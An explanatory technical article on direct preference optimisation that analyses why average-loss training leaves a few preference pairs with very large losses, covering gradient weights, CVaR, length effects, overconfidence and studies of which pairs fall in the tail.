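# Heavy-tailed losses in preference fine-tuning of language models and their effect on worst-case behaviour

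## The loss on one preference pair and how the worst losses are measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Each training example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Every pair has a loss, a number that falls as the model moves probability from the rejected response towards the preferred one. Training lowers the average loss, but the average can fall a long way while the loss on a few pairs rises. Researchers who study worst-case loss in DPO ask where those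 few pairs come from and whether a different training objective would lower their losses.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with DPO before a final stage of reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used DPO after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* used an "online" form, in which the model writes new responses for comparison during training. OpenAI offers DPO to customers as a service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini.

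### From a preference to a loss

Wolfe lists two sources of labels in the plain-language guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*: human annotators and language models that act as judges. Other pairs are labelled without a judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers made 125,000 pairs by taking the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, using the difference in size in place of a judgement. Labels from any of these sources are evidence of which response is better, but they can be wrong.

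The derivation of the loss starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice between two items. Under it, each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

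Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A difference of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest expected reward after a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen model from which fine-tuning starts. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

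$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model, in other words, takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies up the responses with high reward, and rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. If a model is the optimum for some reward, its probabilities reveal what that reward is:

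$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of the two rewards. What remains is the margin, written here for a model $\pi_\theta$ in training:

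$$m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $g(y)$ is the log-probability that a response has gained since fine-tuning began. The margin is the preferred response's gain minus the rejected response's gain, times $\beta$. The per-pair loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the label in the data:

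$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right).$$

Computing the DPO loss on one preference pair takes four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model. Wolfe points out that DPO training still fits a reward model, expressed through the language model's own probabilities, although DPO is commonly described as doing without one.

### The starting value, and what a given loss means

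Before the first update, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, on every pair. If the loss on a pair later falls below 0.693, the model has moved in the direction of the label, and if it rises above 0.693, the model now favours the rejected response more than the reference model did.

The loss depends on how much the log-probability of each response has changed relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −80, and after training these become −52 and −79. The preferred response has lost 2 and the rejected one has gained 1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is −0.3 and the loss is 0.85, which is higher than at the start. The model still assigns the preferred response a far higher probability than the rejected one. The loss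 can also be low when the preferred response has become less likely. If the preferred response loses 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 20, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is only 0.2, although the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response.

Inverting the formula for the loss recovers the margin:

$$-m = \ln\left(e^{\ell} - 1\right).$$

The table applies the conversion to four losses. The third column divides the margin by $\beta = 0.1$ to give the shift in log-probability, and the last column gives $\sigma(m)$, the probability the fitted model assigns to the label.

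| Per-pair loss | Margin $m$ | Shift in log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$ | Probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.51 | 15.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.38 | −3.8 | 0.41 |
| 3.5 | −3.47 | −34.7 | 0.03 |

The loss flattens out just above zero as the margin grows, but keeps rising as the margin falls, at a rate that approaches one unit of loss per unit of margin. At a loss of 3.5, the loss and the size of the margin are already nearly equal. A shift of −34.7 multiplies the odds in favour of the rejected response by about $10^{15}$, but the change per token is small, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 200 tokens, the shift averages −0.17 per token.

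Losses from runs with different values of $\beta$ are not comparable. A shift of −10 produces a loss of 1.31 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 5.01 at $\beta = 0.5$, even though the model behaves the same way. Published values vary a good deal, and so does the notation. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) used 0.1 in *Feasible Learning*. The runs in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used coefficients from 0.05 to 2, but that paper uses $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the coefficient. The meaning of "margin" also varies. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means the difference before multiplication by the coefficient.

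### Averages, quantiles and the worst fraction

Standard DPO is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training: among the parameter settings a model could have, training seeks the one with the lowest mean loss over the $n$ training pairs,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

If eight of ten pairs have a loss of 0.2, one has 0.9 and one has 3.5, the total is 6.0 and the mean is 0.60. This is below the starting value of 0.693, so the model has improved by the measure that training uses. The pair with a loss of 3.5 contributes 58% of the total, and without it the mean would be 0.28.

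Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.45 on each of the eight easy pairs, 0.9 on the ninth and 1.5 on the tenth. The total is again 6.0 and the mean 0.60. Average-loss training therefore does not favour either model, although the worst loss in the second is less than half that in the first. The numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. When Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with average-loss training, the held-out pairs had a mean loss of 0.395 and a maximum of 3.395.

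Seeing how the two models differ requires the whole distribution of losses. The cumulative distribution $F(u)$ is the share of pairs with a loss of at most $u$. For the first model, it jumps to 0.8 at a loss of 0.2, to 0.9 at 0.9, and to 1 at 3.5. For the second, it stays at zero until 0.45 and reaches 1 at 1.5. The curves cross because the first model has more pairs with a very low loss, which makes its curve higher on the left, while the second has no pair with a loss above 1.5, which makes its curve higher on the right. A higher curve at the right-hand end means fewer pairs with a high loss.

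The same curve gives quantiles when read from the other axis. The quantile at level 0.8 is the smallest loss that at least 80% of pairs do not exceed, which is 0.2 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. A quantile marks where the tail begins but does not show how far the tail extends. If the worst loss in the first model were 35 instead of 3.5, its 0.8 quantile would still be 0.2.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that machine learning borrowed from finance, fills that gap. It is the mean loss of the worst stated fraction of pairs. For the worst fifth of the ten pairs, it is the mean of 0.9 and 3.5, or 2.2, in the first model, and 1.2 in the second. The choice of formula matters in small samples. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, write $\alpha$ for the tail fraction and first define CVaR as the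 expected loss given that the loss is at or above the quantile at level $1-\alpha$. Applied literally to the first model with $\alpha = 0.2$, this goes wrong. The quantile is 0.2, all ten pairs are at or above it, and the answer comes out as 0.60, the plain mean. Their second formula does not depend on the distribution being continuous:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\ell_i - t,\, 0) \right\}.$$

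At $t = 0.9$, only the worst pair contributes to the sum, and it adds 2.6. Dividing by $\alpha n = 2$ gives 1.3, and adding $t$ gives 2.2, as it should. No other $t$ gives a smaller value.

CVaR ranges from the mean loss at $\alpha = 1$ to the maximum loss at $\alpha = 1/n$. The maximum loss is the largest per-pair loss in the set, which is 3.5 for the first model. CVaR gives every pair in the chosen fraction the same weight. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, criticise this because it leaves no way to give more weight to the very worst losses than to the merely bad ones. They also index CVaR by the quantile level, which they call $\beta$, so the worst fifth is $\beta = 0.8$ in their notation. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of DPO.

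### Two senses of "heavy-tailed"

Machine learning researchers often call a distribution like the first one heavy-tailed, meaning that a few losses lie far above the rest. Ramirez and colleagues use the term this way when they conclude that feasible learning, their method of training with an upper limit on each example's loss, produces "a less heavy-tailed loss distribution" than average-loss training. Plots of the cumulative distribution and of CVaR are enough to support this comparison.

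In probability theory the term has a stricter meaning. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, complain that people use it carelessly, and define it by comparison with the exponential distribution. Under an exponential tail, each further unit of loss cuts the share of pairs beyond it by the same factor: if 1% of pairs exceed a loss of 2 and 0.1% exceed 3, then 0.01% exceed 4. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually outlasts every such rate of decay, however slow. Formally, for every $\mu > 0$,

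$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \frac{1 - F(x)}{e^{-\mu x}} = \infty.$$

The normal distribution fails this test, and so does the exponential itself. The Pareto distribution, often used to describe wealth, passes.

DPO losses cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on the length of its text, so only finitely many preference pairs are possible. Each has a finite loss, so there is a largest possible loss and no tail beyond it. The strict definition could still be a good approximation over the range that matters, but showing this would take careful analysis of the tail itself. Nair and colleagues warn that no single method of detection is reliable, and recall that better statistical analysis did not support early claims of heavy tails in the internet's network graph and in the power grid. The form of the DPO loss also does not create a heavy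 tail by itself. Because a large loss is almost equal to $-m$, the upper tail of the losses has the same shape as the lower tail of the margins. If the margins were normally distributed, the tail would be light, even though a few pairs could still have a loss ten times the average.

A few pairs can have very large losses whether the tail is heavy or light. Theorems about heavy-tailed losses are therefore best read as warnings about what could happen in DPO.

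### Why the maximum is an unsteady measure

The maximum loss is easy to understand, and a guarantee about every pair would have to bound it. But it is the loss on a single pair, so one mislabelled pair in the held-out set can determine it. It also tends to grow with the number of pairs. Suppose that one in a thousand of all the pairs a model might be given has a loss above 4. A random set of 100 pairs has about a 10% chance of containing such a pair, a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly contains one. The same model would appear to have a worse worst case on the larger set. Maxima are therefore useful for comparing two models on the same pairs, but are of little use for comparing sets of different sizes, such as a large training set and a small test set.

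CVaR is steadier than the maximum because it averages the worst losses. In a set of 1,000 pairs, the worst 5% is 50 pairs. If the largest loss rises from 3.5 to 8, the CVaR rises by only 0.09.

CVaR's advantage in reliability over the maximum loss shrinks as the fraction $\alpha$ gets smaller. Mulumudi and colleagues prove bounds on the error of CVaR-based learning that are proportional to $1/\alpha$, so moving from the worst 20% to the worst 1% makes the bound 20 times as large. A matching lower bound shows that better analysis would not remove this factor. They also show that when losses are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, a single observation can change which of two models has the lower measured CVaR, even if one is clearly better on the full distribution. The chance of this falls as the sample grows but does not vanish. Holland and Haress also warn that simple estimates of such tail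 measures have very high variance under heavy-tailed losses. In a held-out set of a few hundred pairs, the worst 1% is two or three pairs, so its CVaR is barely more reliable than the maximum.

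## Why training on the average leaves some pairs with large losses

A preference pair affects training through the gradient of its loss, which describes how the loss changes with the model's parameters. A pair's loss can grow without limit, but its influence on the gradient is bounded. This is the main reason training on the average loss can leave a few pairs with much larger losses than the rest.

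### The gradient weight and its ceiling

Differentiating the per-pair loss with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{-e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m).$$

The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the two log-probabilities of the model in training. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

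The bracket is the direction that raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. Since $\sigma(m) = e^{-\ell}$, the weight follows directly from the loss:

$$w = \sigma(-m) = 1 - e^{-\ell}.$$

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives a starting weight of 1/2 for every pair. The weight falls continuously as the margin grows. If the margin becomes negative, the weight rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so no pair's weight can reach double its starting value, however badly the model misorders the pair.

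Rafailov and colleagues say the weight emphasizes pairs that the model orders wrongly, and report that the method without it could make the language model degenerate. The weight does emphasize these pairs, but only modestly. The table applies the formula to the first model in the earlier ten-pair example.

| Pairs | Loss of each | Share of total loss | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
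| Eight easy pairs | 0.2 | 27% | 0.18 | 48% |
| Ninth pair | 0.9 | 15% | 0.59 | 20% |
| Worst pair | 3.5 | 58% | 0.97 | 32% |

The worst pair accounts for 58% of the loss but only 32% of the weight. If its loss rose tenfold to 35, it would account for 93% of the loss and still only 33% of the weight. (The comparison leaves out the length of the bracketed vector, which also differs between pairs.)

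The coefficient $\beta$ determines how sharply the weights differ. For two pairs with log-probability shifts of −10 and +10, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.993 and 0.007 at $\beta = 0.5$. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, analyse the same effect in SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over length. They find that a larger coefficient strengthens the gradient on misordered pairs and suppresses it on well-separated ones, so adjusting one group's gradient also affects the other's.

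When $\beta$ is small, misordered pairs can get only slightly more weight than correctly ordered ones. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports weights measured at $\beta = 0.1$ for a loss of the same form, applied to models of molecules. On three datasets, misordered pairs had on average 15%, 28% and 32% more weight, largely because most of them were only slightly wrong. Margins, and therefore weights, may vary more in language models.

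### Shared parameters

A bounded weight matters more because all pairs share one set of parameters, so a step that lowers the loss on one pair can raise it on another. If each pair had its own parameters, even a small gradient would eventually lower its loss.

The simplified model in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* makes this easy to calculate. Each pair $i$ has a fixed vector $\delta_i$, the difference between the features of its two responses, and its margin is $\beta\, v^\top \delta_i$, where $v$ holds the trainable parameters. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$ changes $v$ by $\eta \beta w_i \delta_i$. It follows that a step on the average of $n$ pairs changes the margin of pair $j$ by

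$$\Delta m_j = \frac{\eta \beta^2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \delta_i^\top \delta_j.$$

The pair's own term in this sum is always positive, but another pair's term is negative if its vector points the opposite way. This could happen, for example, if the preferred answer is the more detailed one in most pairs in a dataset and the shorter one in a few.

Suppose that in the ten-pair example all the vectors have length 1, the eight easy pairs' vectors share one direction, and the inner product of that direction with the worst pair's vector is −0.8. Suppose also that the ninth pair's vector is perpendicular to all the others. The worst pair's own term is 0.97, and the eight easy pairs together contribute 1.45 × (−0.8), or −1.16. The sum is −0.19, so the worst pair's margin falls and its loss rises. The easy pairs' margins rise, and the average loss falls.

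With only eight easy pairs, this would not last, because their weights fall along with their losses. At a loss of about 0.16 each, they would no longer outweigh the worst pair. But real datasets have thousands of pairs. Ninety-nine pairs with a loss of 0.01 have a combined weight of 0.985, slightly more than that of one pair with a loss of 3.5. A large majority of pairs that the model already fits well can therefore keep it from improving on a single pair that it fits badly.

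In a real language model the vectors change during training, but the same formula holds approximately for a small step if gradients of the log-probabilities replace the features. Ramirez and colleagues note that, in general, training on the average loss lets a model do badly on some examples if it compensates on others. They do not measure how much the gradients of different preference pairs conflict. Interference between pairs is therefore inferred from the mathematics, and how much of the tail it causes in DPO is unknown.

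The model also uses the same parameters for both responses in a pair, and the responses often share much of their wording. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason both can become less likely during training. Shared wording makes the bracket in the gradient small because its two terms nearly cancel. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) tested an extreme case with 100 synthetic pairs of almost identical responses. DPO stalled at an average loss of 0.17, well below the starting value of 0.693, so near-identical wording slowed training without producing large losses.

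### Long responses

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a small change per token can produce a large margin when responses are long. Suppose both responses in a pair have 100 tokens, and the preferred one loses 0.02 of log-probability per token while the rejected one gains 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is −0.4 and the loss is 0.91. With 1,000 tokens in each response, the same change per token gives a margin of −4 and a loss of 4.02.

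Unequal lengths can produce a negative margin even when the change per token is the same in both responses. If every token's log-probability falls by 0.02, the total falls by 16 for a preferred response of 800 tokens and by 4 for a rejected response of 200 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is −1.2 and the loss is 1.46. *Limite 1B* (2026) avoids this by averaging the log-probability change over each response's tokens, with a coefficient of 5. This matches ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ when both responses have 50 tokens, and at $\beta = 0.005$ when both have 1,000.

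Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an example in which length alone makes the margins vary. Two prompts have the same average response length and the same difference per token, but response lengths vary more for one prompt than for the other. The summed margins therefore vary more for that prompt, and dividing by length removes this extra variation. In their training runs with Llama 3.1 8B, adding this division to one version of their method raised its win rate against DPO from 55.8% to 65.3% on 800 prompts. But a win rate measures how often a judge model scored one method's outputs higher, which gives little information about the spread of the losses.

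Direct measurements of the effect of length conflict. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked the summed log-probability change over 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem. The sum rose as tokens accumulated in every solution, and longer solutions tended to end with a higher total. However, the model was trained with reinforcement learning, not DPO, and the measurement covered single responses instead of pairs. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) examined DPO itself on test pairs and found reward differences close to 0.1 whatever the difference in length. This is evidence that length does not generally cause extreme margins, although a margin of 0.1 means a loss of 0.64, so the model had moved little from its starting point on those pairs.

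The two results may be compatible, because *LaSeR* used responses that the trained model wrote, while the test pairs came from a fixed dataset. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward's dependence on a feature such as length can differ between a fixed set of responses and the responses a trained model produces. The multiplying effect of length follows from arithmetic, but none of these measurements shows that long responses account for the upper tail of DPO losses.

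### Confidence that does not carry over to new pairs

The weight of an easy pair shrinks but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing its margin. For a pair that always receives the same label, no finite margin minimises the logistic loss. Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with one label, which makes every preference look certain.

Suppose judges would choose the preferred response nine times out of ten. The margin that minimises the expected loss is $\log 9$, or 2.2. At this margin, the loss is 0.11 when a new judgement agrees with the model and 2.30 when it does not, for an average of 0.33. If training pushes the margin to 6, the loss on agreement is almost zero and the loss on disagreement is 6.00. Most judgements now have a smaller loss, but the largest loss has more than doubled and the average has risen to 0.60.

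Ramirez and colleagues warn that minimising the average loss can make models overconfident. In their experiments, an image classifier trained this way reached 100% accuracy and a loss of 0.00 on its training images, but 93% accuracy and a loss of 0.30 on test images. If the 7% of test images it got wrong accounted for almost all of the test loss, their average loss was about 4.3, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of around 1%. In a second task, estimating age from photographs, the largest squared error was 0.37 in training and 11.11 in testing.

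Overconfidence on unseen pairs is a plausible explanation for the result of the DPO experiment. Average-loss training produced more held-out pairs with very low losses, and more with very high losses, than feasible learning did. But interference between pairs or wrong labels could produce the same pattern, and the experiment did not test overconfidence separately.

### Losses that grow faster on misordered pairs

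If the ceiling on the weight is part of the problem, a loss that grows faster than the logistic loss should give misordered pairs more weight. Mohri and Zhong compare several losses in this way and call the faster-growing ones "heavy-tailed". The term describes the shape of the loss function, not how losses are distributed across pairs.

Their main example is the polynomial hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-u)^k$, where $u$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. The loss is zero when $u$ is at least 1. As $u$ falls below 1, the loss grows linearly for $k=1$, quadratically for $k=2$ and cubically for $k=3$. They also consider losses that level off, such as the mean absolute error, which can be written as $1-\sigma(u)$. The table gives the weight of a pair under each loss, meaning the size of the loss's slope, with all coefficients set to 1.

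| Score difference $u$ | Logistic (DPO) | Squared hinge | Cubic hinge | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| −3.5 | 0.97 | 9 | 61 | 0.03 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 22 | 363 | 0.00005 |

The cubic hinge would give the worst of the ten pairs 91% of the total weight instead of 32%, and would give the eight easy pairs none. With the mean absolute error, a badly misordered pair has almost no influence.

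The theoretical argument for fast growth concerns models with limited capacity. If a model can separate two scores by at most $K$ but the training objective requires a larger separation, $\gamma$, some loss remains however long training lasts. Mohri and Zhong divide this remaining loss by the loss at $-\gamma$, which gives a floor on one term in their bound on the ranking error. The ratio is about $1 - K/\gamma$ for the logistic loss and $\left(1 - K/(1+\gamma)\right)^k$ for a hinge of degree $k$. With $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 20$, it is 0.50 for the logistic loss and 0.14 for the cubic hinge.

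The experiment testing this prediction used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, with a required separation of 1. To restrict capacity, only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adapters of rank 8) was trained. Each run lasted 550 steps, chosen so that short training would not explain the results, and was repeated with five random seeds. DPO's logistic loss stalled at a ranking accuracy of 71.6%, while IPO, a method with a squared loss, reached 94.5% and the cubic hinge reached 99.7%.

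The differences are far larger than the variation between seeds, which was about one percentage point or less. They support the claim that the logistic loss puts too little pressure on misordered pairs to correct them all when capacity is tight. But human judgements are often inconsistent, so an accuracy of 99.7% on them probably reflects a close fit to the training pairs more than an ability to predict new ones. Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the remaining losses were, because it only counts each pair as right or wrong. Some of the cubic hinge's advantage may also have come from larger steps, unless the optimiser compensated. At equal scores and a required separation of 1, its slope is 12, while that of the logistic loss is at most 0.73 times its coefficient. A cubic loss would also force the model to fit pairs with the wrong label.

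### Guarantees about the average

Theoretical work on DPO gives little protection against a bad worst case. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, bound the expected loss over all the pairs a model might meet, measured as an excess over the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of $n$ training pairs, the excess is at most

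$$\text{approximation error} + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24} + 8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}, \qquad M = \log\left(1+e^{2B}\right).$$

The approximation error shrinks as the network grows. The term $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the network can fit random noise. The last term accounts for random variation in which examples are sampled.

The remaining term, $\mathcal{I}$, measures how far people's preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, and a larger network cannot remove it. Suppose judges always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. DPO gives each response a single score, so the three margins must add up to zero. The average loss is lowest when all three margins are zero, which gives a loss of 0.693 on each pair. Inconsistent preferences of this kind leave a moderate loss on every pair involved rather than extreme losses on a few.

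The constant $M$ appears because Wills and colleagues clip every score to between $-B$ and $B$, so no pair's loss can exceed $M$. The proof needs this limit because, without it, one rare pair outside the sample could have a loss large enough to change the expected value, and no finite sample could rule that out. $M$ also affects the strength of the guarantee. With $B = 5$, $M$ is 10, and for 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence the last term alone is 0.27.

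In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) use a different measure, the shortfall in reward compared with the best possible model, which is also averaged over prompts and responses. They analyse models whose log-probabilities depend on a fixed set of features, and they assume limits on the size of the features and parameters. These assumptions keep the margins within a fixed range before training begins.

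A low average loss gives only a limited guarantee even of average accuracy, the share of pairs the model orders correctly. Wills and colleagues show that the shortfall in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.005 guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best achievable. Mohri and Zhong prove that no useful guarantee of this type exists for neural networks trained with standard losses. The results are consistent because Wills and colleagues measure the excess against the best of all possible predictors, while Mohri and Zhong measure it against the best model of the kind being trained. If no model of that kind can score two nearly identical responses more than slightly apart, a model that gives them equal scores has almost the lowest loss available but fails to rank them.

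The average loss limits how many pairs can have a large loss. If the mean is 0.4, at most 10% of pairs can have a loss of 4 or more. But the mean barely limits the loss on any single pair. With a mean of 0.4 over 1,000 pairs, one pair could still have a loss of 400. Clipping the scores at $B = 5$ would cap the loss on every pair at 10, but the same cap would apply to an untrained model.

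## Which preference pairs have the largest losses

Some pairs can keep a large loss because the gradient weight is bounded and the pairs share parameters. Four kinds of pair are plausible candidates. In the first, the label is wrong, so a model that has correctly learned the general pattern gets a high loss. In the second, the two responses are nearly equal in quality and the label is close to random. In the third, people disagree about which response is better, so the label is right for whoever gave it and wrong for others. In the fourth, the label is right but depends on a difference the model cannot detect, such as an arithmetic error.

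How to treat a high-loss pair depends on why its loss is high, which cannot be determined from the size of the loss. Training more on the pair may help if the pair is difficult, but does harm if its label is wrong. Dropping the pair loses little if the two responses are nearly tied, but removes a minority view from training if the pair records one.

### Margins measured in three datasets

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured margins on TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs with quality scores from a language model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from a dataset and then computed the margin on every pair in it. The margins clustered around zero, so the losses were close to their starting value of 0.693. The short training probably explains part of this clustering, because training on 2,000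 pairs can change a model only by a limited amount.

DPO margins from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with those from the 3-billion-parameter model, so largely the same pairs had low margins in both. But DPO margins barely correlated with the margins that a separate reward model gave the same pairs. Some pairs that were clear and correctly labelled according to the reward model had strongly negative DPO margins. A high DPO loss is therefore weak evidence that another judge would reject the label.

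Deng and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter model on sets of 2,000 pairs chosen by DPO margin, after removing the pairs with the highest and lowest margins. The table shows the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Most positive margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
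| Most negative margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

The pairs with the most negative margins have the highest losses, and training on them did far more harm than training on pairs with margins near zero. Yet the model's training loss fell about as fast on them as on the most positive pairs, while on the pairs near zero it levelled off at a higher value. Pairs beyond the model's ability should have been slow to learn, so it is more likely that the negative pairs were consistent with one another but contradicted the rest of the dataset, as they would if they had reversed labels or reflected an unusual taste. This is not conclusive, because a model can memorise some of 2,000 pairs in two passes, and removing the outliers also removed the largest losses.

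### Held-out loss and the order of learning

The opposite reading, that high-loss pairs are mostly too hard for the model, comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. To measure each pair's loss without the effect of memorisation, they split the dataset at random into two halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute the loss on the half that the model has not seen. Three repetitions with new splits produce six trained models and three held-out losses for every pair. The mean of the three is the pair's difficulty score. (Feasible learning provides another sign of difficulty during training itself, because the multiplier on a pair grows while its loss stays above the limit.)

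Their second measure is the "learned step", the training step after which a held-out pair's margin stays above 0.4, equivalent to a loss below 0.51. They tracked 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 runs, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten random samples of training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Pairs learned later tended to have larger losses. Within each model, the correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average held-out loss was 0.92 or 0.93.

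That correlation is partly built in, since both measures depend on the same margin. The stable order is more informative because it shows that the random seed and the particular training sample are not the main reasons a pair ends up in the tail. But such a pair is not necessarily hard in the ordinary sense. A pair with a reversed label would also come last in every run, because every model that had learned the general pattern would order it wrongly.

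Gao and colleagues also use "difficult" in a relative sense. Their difficult group is the 40% or 50% of pairs with the highest losses, so most of it is nowhere near the extreme tail. They trained with $\beta = 0.01$, a tenth of the value in many other experiments. At that value, a pair that would have a loss of 3.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ has a loss of only 0.88. This difference in scale does not affect their method, which uses only the ranking of the pairs.

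### Wrong labels or limited ability

Gao and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs in order of held-out loss, from lowest to highest, and response quality declined once training reached the hardest pairs. They tested three explanations on Mistral-7B, using Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a set of about 7,000 carefully selected pairs. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not remove the decline, so they concluded that wrong labels were not its main cause. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help either, which is evidence against the explanation that the model was forgetting earlier pairs as the data changed. Raising or lowering the learning rate also did not help.

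The flipping test can detect only widespread mislabelling. If 30% of the labels in the hardest group were wrong, flipping every label in the group would leave 70% wrong. The test could succeed only if more than half of the group, or over 20% of the whole dataset, had the wrong label. It rules out mislabelling on that scale, but would miss a few per cent of wrong labels at the very top of the ranking.

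Gao and colleagues also ran a more selective version on UltraFeedback, flipping only the labels that a reward model, ArmoRM, identified as wrong. The win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 12.5% to 13.1%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 15.5% to 15.9%. This suggests that correcting labels helps little, but only if the reward model can find the wrong ones. Deng and colleagues found a weak correlation between reward-model margins and DPO margins, which is a reason to doubt that it can.

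The main evidence for limited ability comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla pairs, again from easiest to hardest, with ten runs per size. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used and took its peak as the best share to keep. That share was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. About 17% of the pairs, then, were too hard for the smallest model but useful to the largest. Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce this pattern, although larger models might tolerate them better. The remaining 19% lowered the win rate even at 14B. These figures are rough because they come from the peaks of curves fitted to results from only three models, all of one family.

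*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some support using a different measure. It estimates a prompt's difficulty from the mean reward of its responses, and reports that difficult prompts contribute little when models train with DPO on their own responses.

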